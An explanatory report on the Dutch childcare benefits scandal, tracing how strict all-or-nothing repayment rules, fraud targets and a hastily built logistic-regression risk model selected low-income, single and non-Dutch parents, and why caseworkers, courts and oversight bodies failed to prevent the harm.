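# Why human checks failed in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

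## Childcare benefit and the people who were supposed to check it

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), which was at its height in the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often for whole years at once. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the finance ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The budget for the whole compensation operation stood at €11.3 billion in March 2026, according to *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a set of official answers to questions from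 the lower house of parliament.

A recognised victim receives at least €30,000, whatever the size of the original reclaim, and about six in ten got no more than that, so the minimum strongly affects the average payment. The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, drawing on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos, reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) gives an account in English. If NRC is right, the state actually wronged fewer than 24,000 parents.

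Money does not cover all of the harm. Some victims also lost their children to out-of-home placement. In its letter on those children, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government treats the wrongful reclaims as the start of a build-up of state interventions in the same families.

### How the benefit works

Dutch parents buy childcare from a nursery, an after-school club or a childminder, and the state refunds part of the bill. To qualify, the parents must work, study or be on a recognised route back to work, and the provider must be on an official register. The amount depends on household income and hours of care. For most of the period it also depended on how many hours the parents worked. Parents must pay the rest of the bill as their own contribution, which is small for a family on a low income.

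The state pays childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate. Before or during the year, the parent reports their expected income and the hours and price of care, and receives a provisional award in monthly instalments. The parent must report any change that could affect the amount, such as a pay rise, a new partner or a dropped nursery day. After the year ends, when the actual income and hours are available, the tax authority sets the final award. It then pays the parent any shortfall, or the parent must repay any excess.

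Two invented families illustrate the danger. Anna is a single mother who earns €20,000 a year and has two children in a nursery. Eva and Daan earn €110,000 between them and send their two children to the same nursery for the same hours. The percentages below are also invented, since the real ones varied with income and from year to year, but they change with income in a similar way.

| | Anna | Eva and Daan |
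|---|---|---|
| Household income | €20,000 | €110,000 |
| Nursery bill for the year | €16,800 | €16,800 |
| Share the state pays | 90% | 35% |
| Benefit for the year | €15,120 | €5,880 |
| Own contribution | €1,680 | €10,920 |

Most settlements are undramatic. Suppose Anna works some extra shifts and her final income lowers her rate from 90% to 89%. She then owes €168. If instead her children attend for 10% fewer hours than she estimated and she forgets to report it, the nursery bills her less, so her benefit for the year should have been €13,608 and she owes €1,512. Repaying that is unpleasant on her income, but the money was for care she never bought.

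Now suppose her car breaks down and she can't pay the nursery her own €140 a month for three months. She is €420 short on a bill of €16,800. If the tax authority paid 90% of what the nursery had received, she would have to repay €378. But for years the tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing, and under that rule she could lose the benefit for the entire year because of a shortfall like this. She would then have to repay €15,120, which is forty times as much and about nine months of her income. She no longer has the money, because it went to the nursery as it came in.

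Eva and Daan could break the same rule. They would owe €5,880, less than three weeks' income, and a household like theirs may well have savings. So the 90% rate that makes the scheme generous to Anna also determines how much she would owe if she lost the award. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter in which the state secretary explained to parliament how the tax authority had selected claims for checking, confirms that people with low incomes receive the highest benefits.

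### The Benefits office

Toeslagen, here called the Benefits office, was the part of the tax authority that ran all this. It is now a separate service of the Ministry of Finance. It paid childcare benefit and three other income-dependent benefits, which helped with rent, health insurance and the general cost of raising children. It served several million households, far too many for staff to read every claim.

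A computer system therefore did most of the work. It applied the conditions of the law, written as a set of rules, to what the office knew about each household. The Ministerie van Financiën's 2021 letter describes the monthly cycle. For each claim, the system drafted a decision with a total for the year, compared that total with the previous one, and prepared a payment order for the new amount. Between the draft and the payment, the office could pull out a claim for a caseworker to examine by hand. The number it pulled out depended on how many caseworkers were available that month, and the rest went on to payment.

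Childcare benefit was harder for the office to check than some of the others. The ministry wrote that the computer system could test the conditions for health insurance and the child-related budget well enough, with an occasional themed check. It wanted a further way of choosing claims to examine for two benefits, childcare and rent. The letter does not explain why childcare was harder, but the conditions suggest a reason. The tax authority has its own records of income, but it has to learn from the parent or the provider whether a child really spent 100 hours at a childminder's in March and whether the mother paid her share.

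In principle, an early check helps the parent. Anna's unreported drop in hours produces an overpayment of €126 a month. If a caseworker spots it after two months, Anna owes €252 instead of the €1,512 she would owe at the settlement after the year. The ministry said this was why it checked during the provisional phase, so that mistakes, deliberate or not, could be corrected before a large debt built up.

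It also conceded that the checks often had the opposite effect. Because the office applied the law so strictly, a small error could have large consequences for the right to benefit, and a caseworker who went looking for errors could trigger the kind of reclaim the early check was meant to prevent. Parents also received nothing while a caseworker examined a new claim, which took a month and sometimes several. To keep her children's places, Anna would have had to find another €1,260 a month from earnings of less than €1,700. Parents who already received benefit and had asked for an increase kept getting the old amount while they waited.

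### Seven checks

Software chose and calculated, then, but people stood at several points between a claim and a ruinous debt. In the order in which a case would normally meet them, they were these:

1. The caseworker compared the claim with the conditions of the law, to catch errors and fraud before the money went out.
2. The caseworker's manager, and the management team above, answered for the way the work was done and should have caught careless decisions and instructions that led to bad ones.
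3. The objection officer reconsidered a decision when a parent formally objected to it, and had to catch whatever the caseworker had got wrong in fact or in law.
4. The court (first a district court, then on appeal the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases) had to catch decisions that broke the law.
5. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, looked for improper treatment of citizens, including treatment that might be perfectly legal.
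6. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had to catch unlawful use of personal data, which includes discriminatory use.
7. Parliament, which makes the law and questions the ministers who carry it out, had to catch a law or a policy that was doing unacceptable damage.

Parents had a lot of protection on paper, but how much they got depended largely on what they did. An objection has to arrive within six weeks of the decision, and a court will not hear the case until the office has dealt with the objection. If a mother let the six weeks pass because she did not understand the letter or was too frightened to answer it, only the caseworker and the manager could in practice still protect her from the debt, and both worked for the organisation claiming the money.

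The people checking the office also had different powers. An objection officer or a judge could cancel Anna's €15,120 debt. The ombudsman could investigate her case and publish a damning report, but could only recommend that the office reverse its decision. The data protection authority could find that the office had used her nationality unlawfully, but she would still owe the money, because whether she owed it was a separate legal question. Parliament could change the rule for everyone, provided that enough cases like hers reached its members and ministers answered their questions fully.

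A check could therefore work as designed without preventing the harm. A caseworker who correctly found that Anna had paid €420 too little had done the job in a narrow sense. The harm came from the consequences that the office believed the law required.

### More than one way to come under suspicion

Accounts of the scandal often begin with an algorithm that the Benefits office used from April 2013 to November 2019. This statistical risk model ranked claims for childcare and rent benefit by their estimated risk of error, and each month the office sent the highest-ranked claims to caseworkers. The model did not itself refuse or reclaim anything. The office used it only on provisional awards. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the office did not use it for checks after the end of a benefit year, when it set the final award.

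Parents also came to the office's attention in ways that had nothing to do with a risk score:

- In a CAF investigation, officials started from a childcare provider that they suspected of helping with fraud, and extended the suspicion to the parents who used it.
- The tax authority collected fraud signals about individual people in a register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening or FSV.
- Caseworkers examined some claims that the office had drawn at random.
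- The ordinary settlement after the year could turn up a missing document or an unpaid contribution in the file of a parent whom nobody had suspected of anything.

These routes could overlap, since a mother might have a high risk score and also use a childminder agency that was under investigation. Two parents might also owe the same amount for different reasons, one because the model had put her claim near the top of a monthly list and the other because investigators distrusted the agency that had found her a childminder. Once the office had decided that a parent had no right to the benefit, the amount she owed depended on what it had paid her.

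The lessons of the scandal depend on how parents were singled out. If most of the damage began with the model's selections, the remedy lies in the model's design and in caseworkers' ability to disagree with it. If most of it began with group investigations and a severe reading of the law, the office could have switched the model off in 2014 and still ruined many of the same families. *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's report of October 2021, focused on the unregulated use of algorithms. The ministry's letter came a month later, after a member of parliament had demanded that the government make the selection system public.

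The Ministerie van Financiën's progress report breaks down the recognised victims by the amount of compensation they received and the stage their assessment had reached, but not by how each parent first came under suspicion. It is therefore a misreading to quote the figure of 43,753 as the number of people harmed by an algorithm.

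## Strict rules and pressure to find fraud, 2005 to April 2013

A debt like Anna's arose under two acts of parliament. The Childcare Act (*Wet kinderopvang*) determined who could get childcare benefit and how much. The Awir, a general act of 2005, set the rules on advances, evidence and repayment for all four income-dependent benefits.

### From a shortfall of €200 to a debt of €10,000

The Childcare Act entitles a parent to a contribution towards the childcare costs she has to pay. Article 18 of the Awir requires her to give the office the information it needs to assess her claim. If the office then revises the award and concludes that it has paid too much, Article 26 makes her liable for the excess "in its entirety".

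For example, a parent might have had childcare costs of €12,000 a year. She received €10,000 in benefit and should have paid the other €2,000 herself, but she paid only €1,800. When the office asked for proof, her bank statements showed payments of €11,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office would conclude that she had not proved she paid for her childcare and so had no right to benefit. It would set her award for the year at zero and treat the whole €10,000 as an overpayment.

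| | In proportion | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €11,800 | €0 |
| Benefit due | €9,833 | €0 |
| Benefit already paid | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Parent repays | €167 | €10,000 |

This result comes from the first line, where the office treats partly paid costs as not proven at all. Neither act provides for this. The Childcare Act ties the amount of benefit to the amount of the costs, which if anything supports the left-hand column. Article 26 is often blamed, but it applies only in the last line, where it determines how much of an overpayment the parent owes after the office has calculated it.

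The tax authority chose a strict, all-or-nothing reading of the law when it decided cases. The Council of State upheld that reading for years, then abandoned it in October 2019, although parliament had not changed the relevant wording. So the law allowed the all-or-nothing rule but did not require it.

The strict reading had a purpose. A parent who pays part of the bill has a reason to object if the provider charges for hours that the child never attended. If she pays nothing, she and the provider can both gain from inflating the hours at the state's expense. That is a good reason to scrutinise a parent who has paid none of her own contribution, but a poor reason to take €10,000 from one who has paid nine-tenths of it. Until parliament added one in 2020, the Awir had no general hardship clause that would have let the office treat these two parents differently.

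Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the Benefits office from September 2011 to December 2018, testified under oath before a parliamentary inquiry (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 28 September 2023). He said that simple, tight legislation for a mass process of about eight million payments a month left employees very little room for interpretation. He had about 600 permanent staff and a similar number of temporary staff, few of them with higher education. Looking back, he thought it had been almost impossible to do the job well.

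Delays in final awards made the debts larger. The office's first computer system could not cope with the constant changes in people's circumstances, and over Easter in its first year, 2006, the tax authority bused 600 employees to Utrecht to help make payments by hand. According to Blankestijn, a parent who had received an advance for 2006 typically got the final award in 2009. In the meantime, the office renewed her benefit every December based on the old estimate. If the parent in the example fell €200 short three years running, she could already owe €30,000 by the time the first decision reached her, compared with €500 if the repayment had been proportional.

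### Errors that looked like abuse

Paul Veringmeier came to the Benefits office in 2011, after thirty years at customs, to set up an enforcement team. He found no written enforcement policy, according to his sworn evidence in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* of 2 October 2023. The office had spent its early years trying to get benefits paid, and it had agreed with parliament that it would grant benefits first and could leave checks until the year was over. When staff did find mistakes, they tended to treat them as possible abuse.

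Veringmeier, by contrast, concluded from the large number of these mistakes that citizens were not able to follow the rules. The policy that he and his colleagues wrote for 2012 to 2015 therefore aimed to make claiming easier and to catch errors before payment, with fraud investigation as a last resort. He said that twenty of the about 1,200 people at the office investigated fraud.

The office's plan was fairly humane on paper, but the office had no power to soften the all-or-nothing rule, under which an honest mistake could cost as much as fraud. Members of parliament also wanted tougher checks, after investigators uncovered childminder agencies whose clients paid no contribution of their own. In 2012 parliament passed a law on social security in general that raised the standard fine to the full amount wrongly received for anyone who broke the duty to provide information.

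On 21 April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* reported what became known as the Bulgarian fraud. Gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed rent and health insurance benefit in their names. The office paid the advances before checking the claims, and the supposed tenants had gone home by the time it checked. A mother who is €200 behind with her nursery was also paid in advance, but she otherwise has very little in common with such a gang.

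The state secretary for finance, Frans Weekers, came to the office and faced 300 to 400 employees. Some of them complained that the office had made things too easy. Blankestijn told the Tweede Kamer that Weekers said this must never happen again.

One result was a procedure that people at the office summed up as "no show, no money". The office asked many of the people whose claims it had selected to bring their evidence to a counter, and anyone who did not turn up got nothing. The procedure started before the counters were ready, and documents went missing. A member of the inquiry put it to Blankestijn that some people had waited half a year for their benefit. He accepted that this could have happened in the first phase and said that what the office did then was very bad. He had discussed the procedure beforehand with his superior and with Weekers. He was already critical of how harsh the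 law was, but he told the inquiry that he had not said so to Weekers.

### Staff who would pay for themselves

The tax authority's internal review, *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (Belastingdienst, 2017), traces the funding for tougher checks to a "fraud business case", the argument that extra anti-fraud staff would pay for themselves through the benefit they stopped or recovered. Such a business case works as a revenue target, because the expected savings are the reason for the spending. It is also a poor match for the all-or-nothing rule, which inflates the yield from small errors. A caseworker who finds the €200 shortfall in the example can book a yield of €10,000 under that rule, and €167 without it.

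From 2014 the office set up intensive supervision teams (IST). It planned for better-educated caseworkers to look at a person's whole situation, across all her benefits, and use professional judgement. They would handle the claims that the risk model ranked highest and some of the parents involved in CAF investigations. By October 2017 the teams had the equivalent of 80 full-time staff.

In batches of claims selected by the risk model, between 70% and 90% needed correcting by the office's own standard. Corrections reduced awards by an average of 28.8% in 2015 and 25.6% in 2017. These averages could mean that nearly everyone lost about a quarter of their award, or that a minority lost everything and the rest lost little. On average, 32% of the money that people then had to repay stayed unpaid.

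The CAF cases did worse. In 2017 caseworkers cut those awards by €4.0 million, and €2.4 million of that was still outstanding when the evaluators counted. The evaluators called the yield marginal and could not conclude from the figures that the work was necessary on its existing scale, though they noted that the office had not measured deterrence or political and media attention.

Output targets shaped caseworkers' daily work. In November 2014 the teams were behind on production, and the office moved hours from CAF work to the high-risk claims, but this did not help enough. In the first half of 2015 team leaders were told to stop examining a person's benefits as a whole and to look only at the one the model had flagged. The Belastingdienst could not establish how that decision came about, and the only record it cites is the minutes of one team's meeting. As the work became simpler, some of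 the better-educated staff left, which put more pressure on the others. Little more than a year after the teams were set up, production targets had already removed much of the judgement the teams were meant to bring.

### The launch weekend

Before April 2013, the office already used a spreadsheet, built by its own staff, that gave points to old claims still awaiting a final award. Veringmeier wanted a risk model that could assess new claims before the first payment. In 2012 the office invited the consultancies Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey to present their ideas, and in March 2013 its management chose Deloitte's proposal. The plan was to develop the model in a pilot, evaluate it in September and then decide. Deloitte had told the office that a model needed several months to work well.

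The Bulgarian fraud cut those months to days. Sylvana Simons, a member of the inquiry, set out the dates while questioning a Deloitte manager named Koemans, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023) of the afternoon of 2 October:

- **Thursday 25 April.** The tax authority's management team decided to bring the model into use early, because of the fraud.
- **Friday 26 April.** The office and Deloitte signed their contract.
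- **Saturday 27 April.** At the start of a long weekend that ended with the inauguration of King Willem-Alexander, the office decided to develop and test the model over those days and to start using it straight afterwards.

Veringmeier's department organised the weekend. For each of the two benefits, about fifteen experienced employees from supervision, customer service and the policy and legal department listed the features they associated with faulty claims. Deloitte staff turned these indicators into code. The group then ran the model on old claims that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect, looked at which indicators helped, adjusted them and ran the model again. They completed three or four rounds.

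Veringmeier told the Tweede Kamer that, as he recalled, the model could by the end accurately classify claims as correct or incorrect in 45% to 50% of cases. It isn't clear what that figure measured. He described a test set of 1,000 claims, of which 800 were correct. If he meant overall accuracy, the model did worse than approving every claim, which would have been right 80% of the time. In Blankestijn's hearing, Simons called the 45% a "hit rate", which normally means the share of selected claims that contain an error. One in five of the test claims contained an error, so a model with that hit rate would have done more than twice as well as selecting claims at random.

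The second meaning seems more likely, because Veringmeier remembered that his econometricians were very satisfied. Even so, more than half of the claims such a model picked out would have been correct, and the people who made them would have had to wait for their money.

The group had also run the real claims for May through the model that weekend. As far as Veringmeier could recall, the office's management team decided at its next meeting to act on the results and to keep developing the model while using it. He had advised the team to do so. He said he would have preferred to wait until September, but there was so much outside pressure that this was no longer really possible.

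### What the haste left out

The pilot was the most important step left out. Koemans explained what a pilot is for with an example from the simpler checks the office had used before. Staff had once looked for children registered at a different address from the parent claiming the benefit, which seems suspicious. When they checked the cases, they found separated parents who shared custody. Koemans agreed that a pilot would normally reveal such problems, but in May 2013 the office had to discover them on real claims.

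The office did not measure how well each indicator worked before relying on it. Blankestijn told the Tweede Kamer that he and his colleagues did not think they had time for a baseline measurement. He defended the launch by saying that the core of the model was a proven application, which the office had obtained from Deloitte after long preparation. Only the rules that staff fed into it were new, he said, although those rules determined which families had to wait.

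Software projects usually start with a functional design, a document that describes what the system has to do. Veringmeier said that one arrived in September, together with a description of what should happen to the claims after selection. By then the office had used the model for several monthly rounds of payments. Koemans joined in mid-June and knew of no functional design. He learned how the model worked by reading the code. He could see, for example, that it measured the distance between a family's home and its nursery, but he never saw a written reason why anyone had thought the distance mattered.

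There is no report of the weekend either, which Veringmeier attributed to the hectic pace. Koemans said early in his hearing that keeping so few records had seemed normal to him at the time, but later said he had never worked on another project without records. When parliament asked in 2021 for all the documents about the model, the Ministerie van Financiën could not promise a complete set, because most were working papers that nobody had archived centrally.

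The contract partly explains why no one checked whether the indicators were lawful. It was formally a secondment, in which the office hired people from Deloitte by the hour to help its own analysts. In total, ten Deloitte staff worked on the model up to January 2016, mostly before the summer of 2014. They were to train the model on past cases and apply it to incoming claims. The contract set no data protection requirements. According to Koemans, privacy was the office's responsibility, though he could not recall a document setting this out.

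The office assumed that it had already dealt with the matter. Lawyers took part in the weekend, but Veringmeier conceded that no one had specifically asked them to test the indicators against the data protection act, and none of them wrote a legal opinion. He saw no need for a new test because the model used data that the office already held for paying benefits. But calculating someone's benefit and deciding whether she looks risky are different uses of her data, and he remembered colleagues raising that question, mostly afterwards. He also said that the office did not yet use the term "privacy impact assessment". Koemans remembered an outside assessor interviewing him for one in the spring of 2014, a year later, though he never saw the result.

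At least one of the model's indicators, whether a claimant had Dutch nationality, reflects the events of April 2013. The Ministerie van Financiën gave two reasons for including it: the Bulgarian fraud, and the experience of staff that people without Dutch nationality had more trouble with their claims and made more mistakes. Blankestijn mentioned only a version of the second reason, saying that the office wanted to find a vulnerable group quickly so that it could help them. Veringmeier said that he had tried all weekend to keep the indicators aimed at errors and not at fraud, but if the ministry's account is right, he did not entirely succeed.

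The people involved disagreed about what the model was for. Veringmeier said it was for finding errors. Koemans said it was for finding both errors and fraud, and added that no statistical model could have separated the two with the data available. On 10 May 2013, ten days after the long weekend, Weekers wrote to parliament that the tax authority had introduced risk profiles to detect claims with a possibly increased risk of fraud. Blankestijn, whose staff had helped prepare the letter, told the inquiry ten years later that it would have been more consistent to write about errors, but that he understood very well why Weekers had called it fraud.

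## The risk model, 2013 to 2019

In the days before each monthly payment, data analysts at the Benefits office ran the risk model over the draft decisions on childcare and rent benefit. They then gave the supervision team a list of claims to examine. Koemans, the Deloitte manager, told the Tweede Kamer that the list held little more than the type of benefit and citizen service numbers, which Dutch public bodies use to identify people.

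The statistics behind the list were conventional, even for 2013. An early presentation about the model had mentioned several techniques, including random forests and support vector machines, which can detect complicated patterns but are hard to explain. The project team chose logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Koemans said they chose it so that the office could work out afterwards why a particular claim had scored high. He did not consider it artificial intelligence, but he accepted that this was debatable.

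The office and Deloitte also called the model "self-learning", although it changed only when analysts re-estimated it from past claims. They did this in principle once a month, and a manager had to approve each update before the office used it. The model had two versions, one for rent and one for childcare, and both ran in SAS, a commercial statistics package.

### From past claims to a scorecard

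The analysts started from training examples, which were past claims marked correct or incorrect. Many came from caseworkers' decisions. In 2013 the analysts did not have enough good examples. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the office took some of the first ones from the forerunner of the FSV fraud register. *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), the ministry's data protection impact assessment of the model, states that for correct examples the office picked people who had reported no changes for a long time and marked all their claims as correct, although nobody had established that they were. This contradicts Koemans, who said that a person had looked at every training example. He joined some weeks after the launch and may not have known.

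The shortcut probably affected which claims looked risky. If the examples of correct claims come from people who reported no changes, anything associated with change, such as a house move or a new job, will look like a sign of error, even if claims with changes contain no more errors than others. The office added better examples over time, and in December 2015 it stopped using cases from benefit years up to 2013, so the distortion was probably worst in the early years.

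For each example, the analysts reconstructed the data the office would have had at the time, a step they called "time travel". From these data they calculated several dozen candidate indicators. For childcare, these included income, age, number of children, whether the claimant had a partner, the type and hours of care, the distance between home and provider, and unpaid benefit debts. The office looked for correlations with incorrect claims without first establishing that any indicator caused errors.

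The software then divided each indicator into bands. It might split distance at 10 km if claims beyond that point were more often incorrect. The same bands applied nationwide, so a nursery 11 km away counted the same in Rotterdam as in Oude Pekela, in the rural north-east. The analysts kept an indicator if it helped separate correct from incorrect claims and added information that the indicators already in the model lacked. Koemans remembered that a run typically used 10 to 15 indicators. The rest stayed in reserve and could return the next month, when the training examples were slightly different.

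The result was a scorecard with a weight for each band of each indicator. To score a claim, the computer added up the weights that applied and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if the claim falls into a given band and 0 otherwise. Each b is the weight of that band, and b₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. A positive weight raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The second formula (in which e is about 2.718) converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

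### A worked example

Anna, the single mother from the earlier example, earns €20,000 and pays €140 a month towards her nursery bill. Maria's circumstances are identical, except that her only nationality is Portuguese. Eva and Daan, the couple on €110,000, use the same nursery for the same hours. The weights and dividing lines below are invented. The ministry published the indicators, but Koemans pointed out that the published documents do not give the indicators' weights in each month.

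| Invented weights | Anna | Maria | Eva and Daan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Household income under €25,000 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| No partner | +1.4 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Own contribution under €200 a month | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Many hours of care | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| No unpaid benefit debts | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| No Dutch nationality | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| **Total (z)** | **0.8** | **1.3** | **−3.4** |
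| **Score** | **0.69** | **0.79** | **0.03** |

Anna's low income raises her score twice, once directly and once through her small own contribution. The real model had the same overlap. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the own contribution often added a lot to the score because caseworkers had found more errors among parents who paid little. Estimating all the weights together corrects for some of this double counting, but both indicators still raise the scores of poorer families.

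Koemans told the Tweede Kamer that a score of 0.49 meant nothing in itself and only showed where a claim stood in relation to the others. Anna's 0.69 would mean roughly a 69% chance that her claim contained an error if the training examples contained the same share of incorrect claims as the real ones. But a member of the inquiry suggested to Koemans that there were more incorrect examples than correct ones, and the impact assessment also mentions a shortage of correct examples.

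The average risk score was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The office was interested only in the few claims with the highest scores.

### Who could get onto the list

Each month the office worked out how many claims its caseworkers could handle and took that many from the top of the ranking. It never set a fixed score above which claims counted as suspicious. If caseworkers could handle every claim scoring above 0.75, Maria would have to wait for her money and Anna would be paid. If more caseworkers were available the next month and the cutoff dropped to 0.65, Anna would have to wait too, although nothing about her claim had changed. The office would also have filled its list in a month when hardly any claims contained errors.

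Before taking claims from the top, the analysts narrowed the list to new claims and changes that would raise the benefit. They also left out people whose claims the office had recently checked or whose objections it had just dealt with, and claims that involved someone who had died.

Limiting the list to new and rising claims makes sense if the purpose is to check money before it goes out, but it fits badly with the office's other stated purpose of sparing parents large debts. If Anna's children attend for fewer hours and she forgets to report it, her claim stays the same, so she won't get onto the list however high her score. If she reports that they will attend for more hours, she can get onto it. The model therefore selected parents who had just given the office new information, and it missed those who had forgotten to, unless the office learned of the change from another source.

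Before the final run, experienced staff looked at a sample of the selected claims and judged whether they were high-risk. Koemans said that from mid-June 2013 they agreed with the model in 90% to 95% of cases, and that the office was very satisfied with this. This figure did not measure the same thing as the much lower 45% to 50% that Veringmeier remembered from the launch weekend. The staff gave their verdict on the day of the run, before anyone had asked the claimant for a document, so they confirmed only that the claims looked suspicious to them. Because colleagues with similar experience had proposed the indicators, one would expect the staff to agree with the model. Management received the percentage along with that month's indicators and used it to decide whether to accept the run. Nobody kept a record of those decisions.

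These routines weakened over time. In its last memo to the office, dated 4 January 2016, Deloitte noted that the office had not retrained the model for several months after taking it over. The impact assessment of the Ministerie van Financiën says that in practice the model was not retrained very often before a run, and that staff shortages left little room for samples. In December 2021, however, the ministry wrote to parliament that the model had been constantly in development. The assessment dates from after the model had gone out of use, which may explain some of the difference. But Deloitte had found the same problem five years earlier, so the monthly retraining was probably more an intention than a fixed routine.

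### Why it could not tell error from fraud

The model was a logistic regression trained on claims that people had marked as correct or incorrect, so it could only predict that distinction. A mother who misread the form got the same mark as a fraudster who claimed for a child who did not exist. The office's intensive supervision teams kept a list of people they believed had broken the rules on purpose, but the analysts added some of them to the training examples as ordinary incorrect claims, without recording the suspected intent.

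Marking fraud separately would have helped only if the office had enough proven cases, and if fraudsters differed from confused parents in ways its data could show. Income, family size and distance to the nursery describe a household's circumstances but reveal very little about whether someone meant to deceive. A parent with little money and a complicated life may well make more mistakes on a complicated form, and these indicators would flag her whether she was confused or lying.

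For many examples, the analysts judged whether a claim was "incorrect" by how much a caseworker's check had changed the award. If Anna lost her whole award over €420, her claim would count as just as incorrect as one for an invented child. The score therefore partly predicted how the office would treat a claim under its own strict reading of the law.

### The people it selected

In April 2022 the ministry published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the people whom caseworkers examined after selection by the model with all recipients of the benefit. For the second group, the ministry took one run from the middle of each year. These are the averages for childcare benefit from 2015 to 2019:

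| | Selected claimants | All childcare claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's own yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| With Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The nationality figures imply that claimants without Dutch nationality were roughly six times as likely to be selected as those with it. If the office selected 100 of 10,000 claimants, it would select 21 of the 400 without Dutch nationality (5.25%) and 79 of the 9,600 with it (0.82%). Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 5.5 and 7.5. The ratio is also about six for rent benefit, where 31% of selected claimants and 7% of all claimants did not have Dutch nationality.

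The same calculation gives a much larger ratio for single parents. They made up 77% of the selected group and 14% of all claimants, so the office was about twenty times as likely to select a single parent as a parent with a partner.

The hours indicator may help to explain this. It measured how many hours the parent who worked least would have to work to justify the childcare the family claimed. In a couple, that parent often has a part-time job. For a single mother, only her own job counts. A figure of 147 hours a month is about 34 hours a week, which is a fairly ordinary working week. She could therefore look unusual simply because she worked nearly full-time and needed childcare.

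Distance to childcare, by contrast, mattered for few people. In November 2019 the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. Of those claimants, 3.8% lived more than 10 km away, compared with 0.9% of the others. But 82.3% had a household income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the others.

The ministry thought that demography partly explained the pattern, because people with low incomes receive the highest benefits and can therefore face the largest reclaims. This is a reason for the office to care more about errors in their claims, but it doesn't show that their claims contained more errors. Koemans said at his hearing that a high amount was no indication of the risk. The explanation is stronger if the office marked a claim as incorrect once the correction exceeded a fixed sum, since the same percentage error leads to a larger correction on a larger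 benefit. In its letter of November 2021, the ministry also conceded that it could not rule out some bias in how the model worked and how the office used it.

### Dutch nationality, yes or no

The risk model did not penalise people for having dual nationality, although accounts of the scandal often say that the algorithm did. Its nationality indicator was "yes" for anyone with Dutch nationality, whether or not they also held another, and "no" for everyone else. A mother with Dutch and Turkish passports therefore scored the same as one with only a Dutch passport, and a mother with British and Swedish nationality got the same "no" as one with only British nationality.

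A "no" on the nationality indicator raised the score. The Ministerie van Financiën stressed in April 2022 that this could never lead to selection on its own. That is true, but selection depended on a combination of indicators, and nationality could still make the difference for someone who also met several others. Koemans said that the people at the top of the list typically met eight, ten or twelve risk factors at once. In the invented example, with the line at 0.75, Maria had to wait and Anna did not, although they differed only in nationality.

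The ministry also argued that a selected claimant would probably still have been in the highest risk group if one of her characteristics had been different. This is plausible for people far above the line. Suppose Maria also had unpaid benefit debts, and they added 1.3 to her total instead of the −0.4 for having none. Her score would be 0.95, or 0.92 without the points for nationality, and the office would select her either way. But the argument fails for people just above the line, and the ministry's published averages do not show how many of them there were.

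For the same reason, the ratio of six does not measure the effect of the nationality indicator. Claimants without Dutch nationality may have had lower incomes or more debts, or have been single parents more often, and each of these would have raised their scores even if the model had contained no information on nationality. They may also have made more new claims. Only new or rising claims could reach the list, but the comparison group includes everyone who received the benefit.

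Later scores support this caution. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Yet among the 1,000 highest childcare scores from 2019, 21.2% of claimants still did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the others. Claimants without Dutch nationality were therefore again between five and six times as likely to be in the top group. One month of scores is not directly comparable with five years of completed reviews, but the disparity clearly remained after the office removed the indicator.

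According to the ministry, the nationality indicator's influence shrank over the years as the training set came to include more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, and the office removed it because it no longer predicted much. It must therefore have contributed more in the earlier years. The childcare model used it in 71 runs from 2015 to 2019, compared with 92 for the most frequently used indicators, such as the amount of unpaid benefit debt. The data protection authority later found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

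The ministry has said that it cannot isolate the effect of a single indicator because the weights kept changing and depended on one another. That is a good reason not to give one figure for the whole period. But if the office still had the training data, analysts could estimate the model for any one month with and without nationality and compare the two lists, which would show the effect of nationality much better than the averages do.

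### The age of a number

Removing nationality also left other information about origin available. One indicator was how long ago the authorities had activated the claimant's citizen service number. The office described its purpose as determining how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The ministry did not draw attention to this indicator in its 2021 letters, but in April 2022 it acknowledged that the indicator could be linked to nationality.

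According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the median age of the number was 28 years for all childcare claimants and 2 years for those the office selected.

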